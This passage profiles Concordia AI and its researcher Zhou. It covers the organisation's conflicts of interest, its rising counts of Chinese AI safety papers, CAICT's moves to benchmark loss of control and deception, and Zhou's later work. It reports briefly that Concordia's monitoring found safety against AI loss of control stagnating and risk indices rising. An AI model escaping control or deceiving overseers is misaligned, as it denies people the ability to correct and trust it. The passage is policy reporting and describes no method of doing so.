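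Concordia AI is not a neutral judge of the question, which is a reason for caution about its praise. The 2024 report discloses that Concordia AI has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though it says none of this work was connected with the report. It also discloses that Concordia AI was deputy chief expert on the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee, which the report describes as the alliance's most active body on frontier safety. But Concordia AI has also supplied some of the sceptics' best evidence. In *AI Safety in China #20*, for instance, it observed that Alibaba's long account of its safety practices was mostly about complying with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

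### The picture in 2025 and 2026

The later editions covered a much larger field. Concordia AI counted an average of 18 papers a month in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, and 24 key groups in December 2024, up from the 11 that Zhou, Ng and Tse had found in May. It suggested that more researchers were making safety their main subject. The counting rule may explain part of the increase in groups. The database by then covered 20 months of papers, and if the three-paper test applied to the whole period, groups publishing at a constant rate would have joined the list because they had more time to reach three papers.

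By mid-2026, Concordia AI's database listed 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, more than three times the rate that Zhou and his co-authors had reported two years earlier. Concordia AI had also thought that interest might be levelling off, since monthly output had been steady through 2024. The podcast's host put the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, too wide a range to say how far behind China was.

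State bodies moved more slowly. In November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI as a "medium-low" priority because it seemed unlikely soon, though it would be very severe. In February 2026 CAICT added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, whose neglect Ding had criticised. The following month China's main standards committee for AI safety created a working group on the subject, under Zhou Bowen. But Concordia AI cautioned in *AI Safety in China #26* that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new list. That spring there was still a gap between plans and published results, as Ding had found earlier.

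Concordia AI had meanwhile begun to test models itself, which avoids the main weakness of counting papers. In May 2026 it reported, based on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It released the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July, with an interactive website. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. The indices rose even though Chinese safety research had grown severalfold since Zhou's count.

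### Zhou's work since the 2024 report

Few public sources document Zhou's individual work after May 2024. He probably contributed to Concordia AI's newsletter, which had more than 700 subscribers by then, but no known issue carries his byline. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists the organisation as the newsletter's only author. Concordia AI also contributed to a DigiChina forum on the Chinese leadership's April 2025 study session on AI, and announced the contribution as its own without naming a writer.

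*China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading list for people starting research on Chinese AI, thanks Zhou, Ding and Oliver Guest for comments on earlier drafts. Ding and Guest are established writers on the subject, and Guest co-wrote the study of China's safety association. The acknowledgement suggests that other specialists valued Zhou's judgement, though it doesn't show what he changed.

Late in 2025 he spoke about China's current policies, regulations and technical standards at an international roundtable on AI governance at the Beijing Forum. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gave him the same title as his DigiChina biography. His rank had apparently not changed since August 2023, while Ng had risen from senior programme manager to head of international AI governance.

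The roundtable is the latest dated evidence that Zhou worked at Concordia AI, and it is about a year old. Wagner, who signed most of the 2026 briefs, was a researcher in international AI governance at the time of the roundtable, so he may have taken over the writing when the newsletter began to carry bylines. Concordia AI was also expanding, and in spring 2026 expected seven new staff members. There is no known announcement that Zhou has left.
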